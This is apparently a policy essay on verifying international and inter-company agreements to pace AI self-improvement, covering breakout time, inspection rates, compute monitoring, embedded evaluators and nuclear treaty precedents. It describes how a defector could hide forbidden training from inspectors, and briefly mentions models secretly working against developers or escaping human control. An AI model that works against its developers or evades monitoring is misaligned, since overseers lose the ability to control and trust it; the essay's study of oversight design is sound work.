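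The best time for an agreement between the United States and China has probably passed, because both know that the United States is ahead. But China might still overtake it, and the less certain American leaders are of winning, the more an agreement should appeal to them. The case for an agreement is stronger for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because none of them can be sure which is ahead, and any of them could plausibly be the one that needs protection in a year.

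### What rivals should tell each other

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined in 2017 what would happen if developers freely released their code and research. He expected this to bring rivals closer together in the final stages of the race. They would all have the same algorithms, and only their computing power and data would differ. That would cause two problems for safety:

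- The leader could not afford to pause, even for controls that it could design and test only once the rest of the system was ready.
- The leader could not use a safety method that made its AI less effective. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, using it would give away the lead.

More teams near the frontier would also make an agreement harder to reach, and at least one of them would probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Openness does make it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, which would normally reassure a rival that fears domination. But Bostrom warns that having many AI systems would not necessarily keep any of them under control, because developers who share code might all copy the same flaw.

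Bostrom is much more favourable to openness about safety methods and goals. Rivals who share a way to monitor AI give away little of their lead. By letting outsiders examine their plans, they can also show that they do not intend to use AI against anyone. He sees value in partial openness, where outsiders help with safety and supervise a project without receiving all of its information.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make all AI research public, including research on capabilities. If everyone observes an agreed limit, letting dozens of companies catch up does little harm and reassures the ones that were behind. But if the agreement collapsed, those companies would start racing from almost the same point, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Sharing capability research is therefore a much better idea once a limit has proved reliable than as a way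 to win trust for one.

### More time and more competitors

A slow takeoff gives rivals more chances to reward and punish each other, but it also gives other developers time to join the race. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, would probably be better than one lasting months or less. Researchers could study AI close to the kind they needed to control, which might make their work several times more valuable. Worry about AI would also spread through society, perhaps leading to hundreds of times as much safety work.

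Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would probably leave many parties with advanced AI, because the first developer would license copies and competitors would have time to catch up. This would keep power closer to its existing balance and make the world less dependent on any single AI system working properly, but they were not sure it would be good overall.

The extra competitors in a slow takeoff are a serious drawback for agreements. If each party independently has a 2 per cent chance of defecting in any year, two parties have a 96 per cent chance of getting through one year without a defection, but ten parties have only a 13 per cent chance of getting through ten years. A slow takeoff would also let companies earn money from AI well before it reached its most powerful form, which would attract still more competitors.

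One defection does much less damage in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. If a company broke the rules in the third year of a ten-year takeoff, the others could cut off its chip supply or renegotiate the terms while they still had the power to. A pact for a slow takeoff can therefore survive some cheating if it includes penalties and a way for offenders to rejoin. In a takeoff of a few weeks, there would be fewer parties, but a single defector could end the agreement.

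Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend trying to slow takeoff but directing safety research mainly at a fast one, because much less other work would get done if takeoff were fast. The same approach makes sense for diplomacy. Negotiators should prepare first for a fast takeoff, since they could still work out penalties and admit new members during a slow one.

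## Whether cheating could be caught and answered in time

If a developer breaks an agreement, the others are safe only if they can stop it before its breakout time runs out. The agreement therefore has to meet one condition:

Time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose inspectors need 12 weeks to find a violation, the other parties need eight weeks to agree on a penalty, and the penalty needs 12 weeks to take effect. In a slow takeoff with a breakout time of two years, this 32-week process would leave the others 72 weeks to spare. In a fast takeoff with a breakout time of six weeks, finding the violation on the first day would not save the agreement, because the parties would still need eight weeks to agree on a penalty.

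Nobody knows how long breakout would take. The newsletter post *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from Hyperdimensional, considers two extremes possible once AI does most AI research. In the milder case, noticeably better models appear every one or two months. In the other, superintelligence arrives within a few months to a couple of years. A defector might need less time than that, because it could gain a decisive advantage before it had superintelligence.

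Inspectors also have to visit often enough. If they came on fixed dates, a defector could start the day after they left, so visits at random times are better. The chance that such visits catch a violation in time is:

Chance = 1 − e^(−p × w ÷ i)

Here p is the chance that one visit finds the violation, i is the average number of weeks between visits, and w is the number of weeks available for detection. The table assumes that p is 0.5 and that the others need two weeks to decide and respond, so w is 4 in the fast case and 102 in the slow one.

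| Average time between visits | Caught in time if breakout takes six weeks | Caught in time if breakout takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 14 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 4 weeks | 39 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 1 week | 86 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

Quarterly visits would be enough for the slow takeoff. In the fast one, even weekly visits would miss one violation in seven.

### What outsiders can see

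A defector could build a secret data centre or do forbidden work in one that inspectors already know about. Outsiders have a good chance of finding a large secret data centre. Sastry and colleagues list several ways to monitor computing power, and the table compares them with evaluators inside the company. Its timings are rough estimates.

| Check | What it can reveal | How soon | What it can miss |
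|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power connections | A large new data centre | Months before it opens | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| International chip registry with spot checks | Missing or smuggled chips | At the next count | Chips that nobody registered |
| Reports from cloud companies and developers | Large training runs | When the company reports | Runs that the company hides |
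| Monitoring of the work chips do | Forbidden training on known chips | Hours or days, if the technology works | Chips without monitors |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company does its research | Days to months | Whatever the company withholds |

Finishing a prohibited training run sooner requires more chips, which makes the violation easier to detect. The next table assumes a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Real training is less efficient and might need two or three times as many chips.

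| Length of the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | About 28,000 | 39 megawatts |
| Six months | About 6,300 | 9 megawatts |
| Two years | About 1,600 | 2 megawatts |

The six-week run would use as much electricity as roughly 30,000 American homes, and the power company would almost certainly notice. The two-year run could fit inside an ordinary factory. A slow takeoff thus gives inspectors more time but also lets a patient defector hide in a smaller building. Chip counts are a better check on such a project than electricity use, because the developer must still obtain the chips, even if it needs only 1,600.

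Some of these tools are already in pilot projects, while others still need basic research. Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring could leak commercial secrets and invade people's privacy, so they would exempt small-scale computing. Some narrow but dangerous models need little computing power and would go unmonitored under this exemption.

### Why self-improvement is hard to see

Forbidden work in a known data centre is a bigger problem in a fast takeoff, because the defector doesn't need to build anything or buy chips. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, compares a data centre training its successor with one answering questions about recipes, but the comparison applies to some kinds of work more than others.

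Pretraining is the easiest AI workload to recognise. Thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so traffic between them is heavy and their power use rises and falls together. Answering customers' questions consists mostly of small, separate jobs. A sensor inside the building could probably distinguish the two, though a satellite could not.

In reinforcement learning, however, chips spend much of their time running the model while it attempts tasks, just as they do for customers. An automated researcher looks even more like a customer, since it uses a finished model in the ordinary way to read papers, write code and propose experiments. A company could move half of its chips from customers to its own automated researchers without changing its electricity bill, so someone would have to read the company's records to find out.

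### What evaluators can see from inside

Embedded evaluators could read those records. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October 2026, gives evaluators the most access so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. The last exclusion could matter a good deal, because a better architecture is among the main things an AI researcher might invent, and METR would have to infer it from its effect on test results.

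Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluator METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators can give the public reasoned conclusions from evidence that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to release. This approach could suit an agreement between rival developers, who need to know whether a rule was broken but have no right to see each other's training methods.

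Speed is a more serious limit. METR's review of Anthropic's research took 12 weeks from start to publication on 5 November, long enough for two six-week breakouts. But METR was answering a difficult open question, and an evaluator looking for one forbidden training run could be much quicker. It could also warn the other parties before writing a report, though only if its contract allowed it.

Measuring self-improvement is difficult even with good access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

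OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
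| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and these terms fall well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage the person most likely to report a secret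 project. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

The biggest gap for a pacing agreement, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four organisations checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Their visits are also temporary, so a defector could wait until the evaluators had gone. Apollo's team of six stays for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

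Evaluators may also have more material than they can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The attack happened in July and the report appeared on 26 August. The investigators already knew roughly what had happened, but they would not know this if a company were hiding a violation.

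Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are discussing how to verify pacing commitments before the science can support it, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to any agreement that requires evaluators to certify a model as safe, but a weaker objection to simple rules. Even without knowing whether a new model was dangerous, an evaluator with access to computer logs could check whether anyone used it for capabilities research during its 14-day wait.

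Rivals must also trust whoever does the checking. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them. Sinha reports David Sacks's objection that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. American competitors might accept METR anyway, but Beijing would almost certainly want its own inspectors in American data centres, and Washington would want the same in China.

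### What nuclear test bans suggest

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away, but allowed underground tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Once the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, they finished the treaty in ten days.

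The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The two countries later carried out more than a thousand tests underground. An AI treaty that covered only large data centres might be equally quick to negotiate, but it would have a similar weakness, because developers would put more effort into algorithms.

The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way to check underground tests. A 1974 treaty between them limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, but American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit, and the United States did not ratify it. In December 1987 they agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan that September. One method used a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave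 crushed faster if the explosion was larger. The scientists could compare the result with seismometer readings and allow for differences in the rock. The treaty came into force in 1990.

The United States and China could run an AI version of this experiment before agreeing on any limits. Each would let the other's inspectors put sensors in one data centre. The host would then switch between serving customers, pretraining, reinforcement learning and automated research without telling the inspectors which it was running. The inspectors' mistakes in identifying the work would show what kind of limit the two countries could enforce. The American and Soviet governments needed nine months for their experiment. The United States and China would have that long if takeoff is slow, or if they run theirs before a fast takeoff begins.

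In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue for preparations of this sort. They are unsure whether a slowdown will be necessary, and want the government to take steps now that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

### How long joint institutions take to set up

Governments need to set up an institution to decide how to respond to violations before inspectors find any, as four well-known joint projects show.

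| Institution | First proposal | First agreement | Start of operation | Time from proposal to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | 1953 | First accelerator in 1957 | Nearly 8 years |
| Intelsat | Autumn 1960 | 1964 | First satellite in 1965 | About 4½ years |
| International Space Station | January 1984 | 1988 | First resident crew in November 2000 | Nearly 17 years |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | November 1985 | 2006 | Research planned for 2034 | About 49 years |

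Part of the delay came from engineering, and an inspection agency would not need to build a reactor or a space station. But the negotiations also took years. The space station's partners signed their first agreement in 1988 and had to write another after Russia joined. ITER's members spent much of their time on the reactor's design and cost, and on whether to build it in France or Japan.

Intelsat was the quickest. Forethought explains that this was because the United States already had the technology and had ordered the first satellite before the other members signed. The United States also negotiated with a small group and left the hardest questions for a later agreement. The talks still lasted about two years, as long as the breakout time in the slow illustration.

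Existing institutions can also be too slow. Intelsat's voting rules let European members delay some decisions by 60 days, more than two weeks longer than the breakout time in the fast illustration. Governments accept such delays because they protect the minority, so a faster procedure would need another way to protect it.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the United States proposed a plan for atomic energy that would have settled in advance much of how cheating would be detected and punished. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, wanted an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous facilities and inspect the rest. Punishment for violators would be certain, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

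The plan drew on an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which had its own version of breakout time. They wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own to respond with.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project. Moscow wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, because it expected the United States and its friends to outvote it. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet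 Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

China could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that let American companies keep their best models while inspectors searched Chinese data centres. Smaller steps that both sides took on the same day would be easier to accept. For example, each could open one data centre to inspectors in the first month and five in the second.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect Iran. Any participant could report a serious violation to the Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If a permanent member vetoed that decision, the sanctions would return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

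Thirty days is quick for diplomacy, but in a six-week breakout it would leave only 12 days to find the violation and make the sanctions work. An AI agreement would therefore need a shorter deadline.

### Triggers, inspectors and authority to halt

Members of an agreement can save most of the time they would spend deciding how to respond to cheating if they choose the response in advance. Companies already have rules of this type, based on capability thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends early and often vague versions of these rules as first attempts for companies to test and improve. That is reasonable for a company's own policy, but rivals need more precise rules, because a vague trigger would leave them arguing about whether to respond, which the rule was meant to prevent.

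Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that the companies' triggers were often imprecise. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would require action. Some companies had clear rules for when to retest a model, based on effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). OpenAI retested after every doubling, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. If effective compute grew thirteenfold a year, the rate estimated for Scher and colleagues' treaty, these tests would come about every three, six and eight months respectively. If it doubled every week, OpenAI would have to test weekly.

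Unlike quarterly reports, triggers based on progress are reached more often in a faster takeoff, but they would still depend on people finishing the tests in time.

Standing inspectors would detect cheating sooner. They would already know the building, the staff and the normal pattern of work, and would not have to negotiate for entry after someone became suspicious. The agreement could treat refusing them entry as a violation in itself, so that a country could not gain several weeks by arguing about access.

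A prompt response requires someone on site with authority to halt work. Sanctions and export bans are too slow for a six-week breakout because the defector can use the chips it already has. Inspectors could cut the power to part of a data centre within minutes, or other countries could disable its chips remotely if engineers had designed them to allow it. If detection took two weeks, the decision a day and the response three days, the total would be under three weeks. A government determined to win could still send soldiers to turn the power back on, but the other countries would know at once that it was cheating.

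In the American CRITIC system, as described in 1979, any government official could write an urgent warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it to the president and other leaders. An AI agreement could divide authority in a similar way, letting any inspector raise an alarm and having a small duty team, with members from each side, decide within hours whether to halt the work.

False alarms would be common. If inspectors checked 200 data centres every week and 1 per cent of checks wrongly raised an alarm, there would be about 104 false alarms a year. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a single real violation in ten years from more than a thousand false alarms. Confirming each alarm with a second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce the false alarms to about one a year, but would also miss some real violations.

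The harm done by a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If each one stopped a single data centre for three days, the parties would lose 0.4 per cent of the year's computing time to all 104. But they would probably be racing again within days if a single alarm ended the agreement. Automatic responses should therefore be brief, local and easy to reverse, with heavier penalties only after a second test confirms the violation.

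People can take a long time to agree that an alarm was false. On 16 August 1997, seismometers detected a tremor near Russia's Arctic nuclear test site within minutes, and American officials suspected a secret explosion. The argument lasted 11 weeks, until the CIA announced in early November that the tremor had occurred under the sea, well away from the test site, and was not a nuclear test.

### How an agreement changes breakout time

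Faster inspections are one way to meet the condition, and lengthening breakout time is another. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares his waiting period between models to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A defector can ignore the wait, but it will need longer to break out if everyone has been moving slowly until then.

Suppose a decisive advantage is six generations of AI beyond today's models, and each generation takes a week to develop. A developer that has already raced through five of them needs only one more week. If an agreement has held everyone at today's level, a defector needs six weeks. If the agreement had instead stopped everyone four generations earlier, when people did more of the research and each generation took eight weeks, a defector would need 32 weeks to reach today's level and six more to gain the advantage, or 38 in total. The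 slow 32-week procedure described at the start of this section would then be just fast enough.

Limits on hardware can add more time. If a secret project had a tenth of a company's chips and its research slowed in proportion, a six-week breakout would take more than a year. Research might not slow that much, because some good ideas need few experiments. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the connections between chips. Small groups of chips could still serve customers, but training one large model across many groups would be much slower. Developers are getting better at training over slow connections, so inspectors could not rely on these limits indefinitely.

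An agreement can also unintentionally shorten breakout time. A joint project that puts all its chips and best researchers in one country would give that country's government a large head start if it seized them. Public research gives every potential defector the latest methods, and a long halt can let better algorithms accumulate until someone uses them all at once. Each of these arrangements might slow AI progress for years but make a violation more dangerous.

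The parties therefore have some choice about how fast takeoff is, and more of it early on. If they set limits while breakout would still take two years, ordinary inspections can catch a defector, and each party can safely keep the limits that make breakout slow. If they race until breakout takes six weeks, they will have to agree, when they trust each other least, to foreign inspectors who can cut the power.
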